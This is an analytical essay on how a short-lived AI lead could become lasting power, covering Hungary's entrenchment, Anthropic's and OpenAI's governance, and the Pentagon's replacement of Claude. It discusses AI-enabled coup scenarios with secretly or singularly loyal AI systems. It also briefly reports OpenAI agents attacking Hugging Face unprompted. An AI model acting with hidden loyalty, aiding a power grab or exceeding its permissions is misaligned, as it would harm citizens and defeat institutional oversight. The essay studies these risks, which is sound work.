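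The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japan had wanted seven, but American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and learned that the government in Tokyo would settle for six if it had to. The American negotiators held out for six, and Japan accepted in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not further fortify most of their Pacific bases. A secret and temporary advantage in codebreaking thus helped to fix a ratio that lasted almost fifteen years. An unreleased AI model that could predict how much a negotiator would concede might be equally useful.

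But the treaty let any member end it after 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired on 31 December 1936.

The naval ratios ended because Japan wanted a larger navy and could build one. Ease of leaving doesn't explain it, since a country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on only three months' notice and almost none has. Leaving that treaty would bring most members sanctions and nervous neighbours for little benefit, and many relied on American or Soviet protection. The naval ratios also depended on Japan continuing to obey them, whereas the Security Council veto requires hardly anything from other countries. A country that leaves the UN in protest loses its own vote without affecting the five permanent members' vetoes.

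### Hungary after 2010

In Hungary, one party used a single election victory to entrench itself in dozens of institutions. Its defeat in 2026 was large enough to test whether that entrenchment would last.

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 53 percent of the party-list vote. The electoral system gave them 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, five more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. An earlier parliament had required four-fifths of lawmakers to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, so that one party couldn't write it alone. But a two-thirds vote was enough to delete that requirement, and Fidesz did so in July 2010, as Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele describe in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012).

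Parliament passed the new constitution in April 2011, and it took effect in January 2012, about 20 months after the election. It protected Fidesz's choices by requiring a two-thirds majority to change laws on many subjects, including elections, courts, the media and parts of the tax system. Fidesz also protected those choices by filling important offices for long terms, with nine years for the chief prosecutor and twelve for judges on the Constitutional Court. The chief prosecutor could stay on after his term until two-thirds of parliament agreed on a successor.

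A three-person Fiscal Council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. Officials Fidesz had chosen could therefore, in principle, have forced a later government into a new election.

Fidesz also removed officials it disliked. The government ended the term of András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, three years early after he criticised its judicial reforms. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his rights.

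If another party had then won 110 of the 199 seats in the smaller parliament that Hungary has had since 2014, it could have formed a government and passed ordinary laws. But it would have been 23 seats short of the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the electoral law or replace the chief prosecutor, and the Fiscal Council could have vetoed its budget. Fidesz and its allies would have needed only 67 seats to keep these rules and officials in place.

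In Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. His government took office in May and soon closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents considered a tool for intimidating critics. *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) describes an eight-year limit for prime ministers, which counts Orbán's past terms and will also bind Magyar.

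The main blow came on 13 July. According to AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026), parliament approved a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session. Boycotting couldn't help Fidesz, because the amendment needed 133 votes however many lawmakers turned up. ProTV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* lists what the amendment did:

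- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's party had chosen in 2024.
- It reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority.
- It abolished the Fiscal Council's veto.
- It restored an age limit of 70 for judges on the Constitutional Court.
- It barred anyone who had been a lawmaker for twelve years from running again.

Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that the age limit forces out the court's head, Péter Polt, an ally of Orbán. Fidesz had made Polt chief prosecutor in 2010. Sulyok could have delayed the amendment, since the president signs new laws and can send them to the Constitutional Court. Tisza threatened to impeach him if he didn't sign within five days. He signed, and left office on 20 July, 99 days after the election, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban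 ally* (2026). Parliament replaced him with Baka, the judge whose term Fidesz had cut short.

Sixteen years of entrenchment thus gave the president about three months. Fidesz may even have made its defeat worse, because its electoral law favours the largest party. In 2014 the law gave Fidesz 67 percent of the seats for 45 percent of the list vote, but in 2026 it favoured Tisza, which had become the largest party.

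Poland had a closer election and a different result. The Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but its ally Andrzej Duda was still president. The new coalition had 248 of 460 seats, and overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone is present. Duda blocked much of the coalition's plan for the courts. In 2025 Poles elected another president backed by Law and Justice, so the coalition still faced a veto. A supermajority threshold protects a position against a moderate defeat, but a large enough majority can use the same threshold against the people who set it. The Security Council veto is much stronger because no majority can replace the consent of its named holders.

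Tisza's use of its majority drew some criticism. Human Rights Watch thought the amendment recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International said Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure. Baka thought the change was justified if it led to a new constitutional order. AP (2026) reported that he warned against "revenge" when he was elected.

In October, Magyar Nemzet's *Megvan, mikor készülhet el az új alkotmány* (2026) reported that Hungary's prime minister thought a new constitution could take up to a year and a half, with a referendum at the end. By December the government had not yet published the bill that would set the procedure, but it expected to do so that week, according to Origo's *Magyar Péter több fontos bejelentést tett a kormányülés előtt* (2026).

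De facto power may take even longer to undo than legal power. One vote can end a president's term, but it can't undo sixteen years of contracts, business fortunes and careers. The amendment therefore also set up an office to recover public assets. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΚΕΦΙΜ* (2026) describes a study in which the Greek think tank KEFiM gives the new government 12 to 18 months to make the most important reforms. If the government does everything well, KEFiM estimates, Hungary could regain about three-quarters of the lost ground in eight to ten years. That estimate depends on whether Tisza gives up the concentrated power it inherited or uses it.

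### Founders who can't be outvoted

A small group can entrench itself in a company without persuading any voters. Founders often protect themselves against dismissal with shares that carry extra votes. If their shares have ten votes each and all others have one, founders with just over an eleventh of the shares can outvote everyone else. A founder with 12 percent of the shares has 58 percent of the votes. But if the company sells enough ordinary shares to double the total number, that founder's share of the votes falls to 39 percent.

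Anthropic's founders have an arrangement that new shares can't dilute. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other directors |
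| A | Public investors, and the founders individually | The other 49.9 percent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

The single Class F share always has 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many Class A shares exist. It carries no right to profits, so its owners can sell their economic stake without losing control.

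The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei needs three others to agree with him. Libnanews' *Anthropic* says that if no majority forms, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

The founders obtained this position quickly. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the filing that they would get extra votes for the first time. Press reports of the plan date from September, though preparations had presumably begun earlier, and the company issued the share just before its listing in November. Investors wanted the stock enough to accept the terms, and the offering and an accompanying private sale raised nearly $120 billion. Anthropic's success in AI must have helped its founders get those terms,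 but founders can get them without a lead in AI, since Google's and Facebook's founders also kept control when their companies went public.

### The trust above the board

The founders' share doesn't give them control of Anthropic's board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public mission, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but the directors it elects could.

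A vacancy can change who has the majority. In early October 2026, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong. The trust could therefore have lost a vote on a board it was entitled to control, just because it had not filled a seat.

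The trust is itself entrenched, because its trustees choose their own successors and no shareholder can vote them out. It has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus, so three trustees could decide who joined. Trustees serve one-year terms but can renew them indefinitely. A group that won over three trustees could therefore control the trust for decades.

It is harder to establish whether anyone else can override the trust. Before the listing, the company's charter required both the trust's consent and large majorities of other shareholders to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one, loops found. The agreement that governs the trust was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can check the founders only while a good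 part of the staff supports it.

The founders' special vote lasts until fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row and a further 450 days have passed. The company then takes back the share without paying for it. Four of the seven founders could leave without starting this process. If the other three still decided by majority, two people could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. Once the share is gone, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the board will come up for election each year. This would slow down anyone trying to take over the company.

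Each founder also owns ordinary Class A shares, which they would keep if the Class F share were removed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million for each of them, including some stock options. That many shares were worth more than $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November.

None of these rights depends on Anthropic having better models than its rivals, but the company's survival might. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company in shares that carry no general vote, but they and other suppliers have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. If revenue fell after rivals caught up, these contracts could give suppliers a lot of influence without any votes, though Zinner knows of no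 case in which a supplier has used one to pressure the company.

Something similar happened to Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork. He controlled most of its votes when it published its plans for a stock listing in 2019. Investors thought the company was worth far less than he had hoped, and it was running short of cash. Within six weeks he had resigned as chief executive and given up most of his extra votes.

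### OpenAI's board and its staff

A board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect if employees refuse to accept the decision. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used that right to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The employees won because the company was nearly worthless without them, but their threat would be weaker if AI could do their work.

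When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation owned about 26 percent of that company at the time, so its control comes from these rights and not from its stake. On paper this is a stronger hold than Anthropic's trust has, since it covers the whole board. But the two OpenAI boards began with almost the same members, including Altman, which weakens the foundation's supervision because the directors are largely overseeing themselves.

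The Foundation's directors choose their successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. But the directors also answer to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and who negotiated conditions before allowing the reorganisation. An insider group that controlled the Foundation would therefore still face two elected officials who could take it to court.

OpenAI may eventually sell shares to the public as well. It said on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing and that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A listing would give its leaders a chance to ask for special votes like those of Anthropic's founders.

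Both companies are subject to a government with police and an army, whatever their charters say. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private company less likely than a government project to use a very large AI lead to rule the world, because the company's government can monitor it and seize it by force. Forethought is less confident about a company's own safeguards. A chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once very capable AI was available.

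### Founding members of an AI agency

Governments could also write AI advantages into international law. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would check how countries regulate advanced AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities. A separate agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The United States and its allies could also develop frontier AI together, in partnership with companies.

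This looks more enforceable than nuclear controls. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that refused to join could not easily buy its chips elsewhere. This leverage would shrink if other countries learned to make good chips, which would give the founding members a reason to write the rules early.

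Any country could qualify under Belfield's chip agreement by regulating AI properly, whereas no country can now qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The founders would still have an advantage if they decided what counted as proper regulation and could block changes to that standard. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, much longer than recent leads in AI have lasted.

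Forethought recommends limiting what the founders of a coalition of democratic countries would keep if they built artificial general intelligence together. They would agree only on temporary rules, with a binding commitment to renegotiate them after a certain number of years. By then, people would know more about what they were governing and have better AI to help them think about it.

Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted to keep small countries from having far too much power per person. Forethought wants the shares fixed so that a country can't gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It admits that fixed shares can become very unfair. Suppose a founding member has 60 percent of the coalition's people and 60 percent of its votes. If its share of the people falls to 20 percent, each of its citizens has six times the voting power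 of a citizen of any other member. Britain and France have benefited from the same effect on the Security Council since 1945.

A temporary arrangement also needs a rule for what happens if the members can't agree on the next one. If the old terms continue, a founder that likes them can keep them by refusing every alternative. If the arrangement lapses, the other members have more bargaining power, but the project might collapse.

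Forethought takes Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as its model. When countries set it up in 1964, the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and got about 61 percent of the votes under an interim agreement. That agreement was to last until the members had a permanent one, so the United States could have stalled. But it wanted other countries to keep using the system, and some Europeans were considering satellites of their own. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40 percent of the votes.

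A private company, Comsat, cast the American votes in Intelsat and managed its satellites. An AI developer could get a similar role in a partnership like the one Belfield describes, which might give its executives influence over a system that many countries depended on. But Comsat lost its management job in 1979, and even before that, the American government could tell it how to vote.

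## AI systems built into the running of institutions

A president with a veto can block a bill alone, but needs officials to make payments and soldiers to follow orders. If AI does this work instead, whoever supplies or directs the AI may gain power inside the institution without holding office there.

This power can outlast the lead. Even if rivals sell an equally good system, the old one keeps running in the tax office or the army until somebody decides to replace it and does the work.

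Building AI systems into the running of institutions has no close precedent. The nearest may be China's customs service, which foreigners ran on behalf of the Chinese government from the 1850s. Robert Hart headed it for almost half a century, and foreigners still held senior posts decades after he left. But Hart depended on thousands of people who could resign, disobey or talk to a newspaper. An AI developer can supply thousands of copies of one model, which behave much alike and can run indefinitely, and it can change all of them with one update.

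### Dependence, control and loyalty

If a tax office uses one company's AI to check every return, the company can threaten to end the service, as any supplier can when a customer depends on it. If the company also decides when the model changes and sets its standing instructions, it can make the model refuse certain jobs. And if the model follows one person's wishes over the office's rules, that person has power over the office even after leaving the company. Researchers call such a system *loyal* to that person, which describes its behaviour and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

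| | What it allows | Who usually has it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Raising the price or stopping the service | The supplier | Moving to another supplier |
| Control of updates and instructions | Changing what the system does or refuses to do | The supplier, or a customer that runs its own copy | Running a separate copy and testing each update |
| Loyalty | Having the system serve one person above the institution | Whoever the system obeys | Discovering it and replacing every affected system |

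If other developers catch up, this helps the tax office most with its dependence on the leader's AI system, because it can then buy an equally good one elsewhere. It helps less if the system is loyal to someone. Nobody will see a reason to replace a secretly loyal system until the loyalty is discovered. If the loyalty is open, the person who benefits from it may be the one who would have to order the replacement.

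### Why rulers need supporters

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted the ways authoritarian rulers lost power after the Second World War. He could establish how 303 rulers lost power, not counting those who died naturally or left office under the rules.

| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
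| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Two-thirds of these rulers fell to members of their own government, army or security forces. Another fifth fell to the public, and in those cases it usually mattered whether soldiers and police were willing to stop the crowds. A ruler therefore has to keep many people satisfied, or at least afraid, and those people can limit what the ruler does.

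Replacing officials with copies of one AI model can make an illegal order more likely to be carried out. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each of whom would independently cooperate with a probability of 90 percent. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Now suppose that copies of one AI model replace 18 of them, and that the model would also obey with a probability of 90 percent. Since the copies all obey or all refuse, the order needs only the model and the two remaining officials to cooperate, and the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

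Real officials watch each other before deciding, so their choices aren't independent, and a ruler can pick the most obedient ones. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, all 18 copies refuse, and the ruler can't avoid this by promoting a more willing colleague.

Replacing staff with AI may also just change which insiders a ruler has to fear. For example, a president with a robot army would no longer need to worry about colonels, but would have good reason to worry about whoever can update the robots.

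### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the best-known argument of this kind. It considers AI that is better than the top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It says these capabilities are far beyond the AI of 2025. It argues, for three reasons, that such AI could let a very small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

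The first is *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly obey one leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country that fears war hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. A rule that prevents this would be hard to write, because heads of state have legitimate authority over armies, and in a constitutional crisis even judges may disagree about which orders are legal.

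A system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the institution but actually serves somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that made it. Davidson and his co-authors think it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent AI system such a loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier as AI does more of AI development. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

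*Exclusive access* means only a few people can use the most capable systems. Those people could use the systems to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in a constitution or design weapons. If everyone had the same systems, different groups could keep each other in check.

The insider group's lead is its exclusive access, which ends when others catch up. The AI systems' loyalties can last longer if the systems are already in use in a government or an army. Forethought points out that exclusive access would make both kinds of loyalty easier to obtain. This is a way to convert a temporary lead into lasting power, though Forethought's argument doesn't use the word "conversion".

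Much of the argument depends on how quickly institutions hand over their work to AI. Armies buy slowly and test what they buy, and no AI can make a factory produce a million robots in four months. Forethought replies that military competition will push governments to hurry, and that a coup doesn't need the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. That seems right, but if only a few battalions were automated, the plotters would still have to keep the soldiers in all the others from intervening.

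Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent bodies. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to prevent any single person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But they think a leader might consider seizing power only after seeing a clear opportunity, so even removable protections could help.

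### Could AI preserve an institution's goals for good?

Institutions normally change as their founders die and successors with different goals take over, and after a century little of the original purpose may remain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could stop this, because it would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for millions, and possibly trillions, of years. *What is lock-in* quotes a general definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

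The claim rests on several steps:

- Computers can store a description of the goals, or a whole AI system that understands them, and correct errors by comparing copies.
- Developers can build AI that reliably pursues those goals.
- The institution can check its current AI against stored earlier versions and replace any that has drifted.
- The institution is strong enough to survive natural disasters and defeat any outside opponent.

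The storage step is the easiest to believe. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of a file, each with a 1 percent chance of damage in a given year, and uses the intact copies to repair the damaged ones. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

The last step, protecting the institution from its opponents, is much harder. If they have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore consider an institution that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up and defend, or one that nobody can challenge militarily. A company that was four months ahead and then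 lost its lead would be neither, so a court could close it even if its AI had preserved its founders' goals perfectly.

The argument also assumes, without showing it, that AGI will be far more reliable than today's agents, which may turn out to be true. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and a group that wanted to rule through AI would need systems that never did anything similar to the group itself. Stored copies don't solve this, because a fault from training would be in all ten of them. The storage figure is so small because it treats the copies' failures as independent, and failures from a shared fault wouldn't be.

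Institutions can also protect themselves by using several suppliers. If two suppliers share the work equally and the institution dismisses one, the other must double its work. With four, each of the remaining three needs to do only a third more. This works well against dependence but less well against secret loyalty, because a quarter of an army might be enough for a coup.

Whoever owns the computers can turn the AI off, but this becomes more disruptive once the people who used to do the work have gone. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide all of its 10,000 benefit claims a day and would need 60 working days to install another system. Turning the AI off would leave 600,000 claims waiting. If the agency had kept enough staff to handle 30 percent of the claims, the backlog would be 420,000, which is still bad but might be tolerable in an emergency. An owner that can't manage without the AI has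 little control over its supplier, so an institution needs to maintain working alternatives before any dispute begins.

### AI for a dollar

The American government began using AI widely at prices close to zero. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 a few days later, Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI agreed to charge 42 cents for 18 months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the number of generative AI projects at 11 agencies had already risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

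These were ordinary introductory offers, but because four companies made similar ones within two months, agencies could try several systems and no company became the government's only supplier. The contracts also gave the companies no right to a second year. OpenAI's $1 price was due to end in August 2026, while xAI's introductory price runs until March 2027.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models. By the end of August 2026, these included ChatGPT and Grok.

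Use of GenAI.mil is still fairly shallow. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another official pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil doesn't let users build agents or connect it to their email. A chatbot used this way is much easier to replace than an agent would be.

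### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Claude was more deeply embedded in the Pentagon's classified systems. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it through the software company Palantir since November 2024, according to the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. It was part of Maven, a Palantir-run system the military uses to organise intelligence. Analysts sorted satellite images and drone footage with Maven, then used Claude and other models to help with tasks such as identifying possible targets.

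In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to hostile countries. He gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

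The Pentagon missed the deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other suppliers, and that everything in Maven had moved months earlier. Several people familiar with the matter contradicted him in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. They said Claude was still part of Maven, and that the military had used it in operations against Iran as late as the end of September. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

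The Pentagon took just over seven months to replace Claude, although it already had contracts with three other leading developers and its head wanted to stop using Claude. That is longer than the four months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones. This case suggests that a supplier that loses its lead can expect to keep an important customer for months, not decades. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play". The war probably slowed the change too, since few commanders would want to change tools in the middle of a campaign.

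It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hindered operations. Neither man is neutral, because Michael had pushed for the change and Sankar's company had carried it out. Michael did concede to Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind the others.

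Officials remained interested in Anthropic's future models. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, wrote in *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) that the Pentagon had continued to seek a contract right after blacklisting Anthropic, and that the government was still discussing sensitive uses of the company's Mythos model. Those talks gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but that power came from having a better model than its rivals and would disappear once they caught up.

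### What the courts made of the supplier's control

The two courts disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over Claude once the military was using it. Lin ruled in August that the company had no back door into models running on national security systems. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

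A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that its motives were irrelevant.

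By this reasoning, control over updates is a risk even if nobody has misused it. Any supplier that trains its own model could pose the same risk, including the three that replaced Anthropic. Those three differ from Anthropic mainly in that they accepted the Pentagon's terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

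The government could do more than change supplier. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force Anthropic to supply its technology. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its Pentagon contract. An insider group that hoped to control a government through its AI would face the same threats as soon as it openly refused an order.

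The dispute also shows a tension in Forethought's advice. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to have several suppliers, so that no one company has too much power over them, and they want suppliers to write limits on misuse into government contracts. But a government with several suppliers can give its work to whichever one refuses the least. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's contractual limits because it had other suppliers. Such limits will hold only if all the leading developers insist on them or the law requires them.

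## What a small group could complete in a few months

An insider group that expects rivals to catch up in six months can count only on positions it can build in less time than that. By recent standards, a three-month lead is ordinary and a twelve-month lead would be very long. The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, so a supplier can keep a customer for a while after losing its lead, but it has to win that customer while it still leads.

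### Buildings

For the RAND model, Sytsma assumed that a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip plant 2.5 to 6.5 years. A company that began either on the first day of a twelve-month lead would finish after the lead ended.

One source for those ranges, Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, gives shorter times for chip plants. The construction company Exyte puts them at 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. American builders spend the first 14 months on design and permits and the next 24 on construction. In Taiwan, where crews work around the clock, the two stages take 6 and 13 months. If AI produced the designs and permit applications instantly and officials approved them the same day, a plant would still take 24 months in the United States and 13 in Taiwan.

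Most of the remaining time goes on physical work. A plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour and may contain 2,000 production tools, each with about 50 connections to power, water, gas and so on. Will Hunt, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in Morning Brew's *The US wants to get better at manufacturing chips* that constructing the building can take a year or more, and installing and testing the equipment can take another. Paying for faster construction may only produce an empty building sooner, because toolmakers have backlogs worth billions of dollars, as Shilov notes in *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

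Data centres are quicker to build. Epoch AI's range for large sites is just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction begins, so the range leaves out the time it takes to find a site and arrange its electricity. The fastest schedule Quartz (2026) reports is for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which the company aimed to bring to a gigawatt within 12 months.

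xAI's first Colossus was much faster still. According to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company had heard that it would take 24 months and finished in 122 days, by fitting out a former Electrolux factory. A group in a hurry would therefore do best to buy a building. Even so, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between finishing a roof and starting operation, for installing the racks and the network. The processors can take a long time to arrive too, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes lengthy negotiations and deliveries for orders of tens of thousands.

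### Laws and treaties

A legislature can act much faster than a builder if its members are frightened enough. On 20 September 2008, during a banking crisis, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy up to $700 billion of bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives voted down a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. The Senate passed another version on 1 October. The House agreed on 3 October, and President Bush signed it that afternoon, 13 days after the Treasury sent its proposal.

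The Treasury drafted a clause that would have stopped any court from reviewing its decisions, but Congress removed it and added several layers of supervision. The Treasury's power to buy assets ended two years later. Better AI would have shortened the 13 days only slightly, since the three-page draft can't have taken long to write.

Some emergency laws stay in use long after the emergency that prompted them. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible. The operative part was a single sentence. Presidents relied on it for more than twenty years, including against Islamic State, which did not carry out the attacks. An insider group might draft a similar sentence in advance and propose it in the next emergency, though it couldn't know when that would be.

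Without a crisis, even California's SB 53 needed about a year from introduction to taking effect, and that was quick.

Treaties vary even more in how long they take. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to agree on a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the treaty took effect that October. They were able to move this quickly partly because their governments had been discussing a ban for years. The conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention ran from 1973 to 1982, and the convention took effect in 1994.

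### Contracts, shares and customers

Two parties can sign a contract in a weekend if one of them is desperate. Over one weekend in March 2008, JPMorgan agreed to buy the failing bank Bear Stearns for $2 a share. A week later it raised the price to $10, largely to win over angry shareholders, and it completed the purchase on 30 May.

Buying a healthy company takes longer. Elon Musk began buying Twitter shares at the end of January 2022. He passed 5 percent in March but disclosed this only on 4 April, after the legal deadline. The American securities regulator later claimed that the late disclosure saved him at least $150 million. Twitter's board accepted his offer three weeks after the disclosure. He then tried to withdraw, Twitter sued, and he took over on 27 October, almost nine months after his first purchase.

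Large government contracts take longer to win and are easier to lose. In July 2018, the Pentagon asked for bids on a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and it chose Microsoft 15 months later. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. A technical standard can spread faster if its owner asks for little in return. OpenAI announced support for the Model Context Protocol in March 2025, four months after Anthropic released it.

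The table compares these build times with leads of 3, 6 and 12 months.

| Position | How long it has taken | Lead that would be enough | Does it survive catch-up? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply or purchase contract | Days to months | 3 months | Until it expires | The other party, a court, a government |
| Control of a listed company | Almost 9 months for Twitter | 12 months | Yes | Competition authorities, a government |
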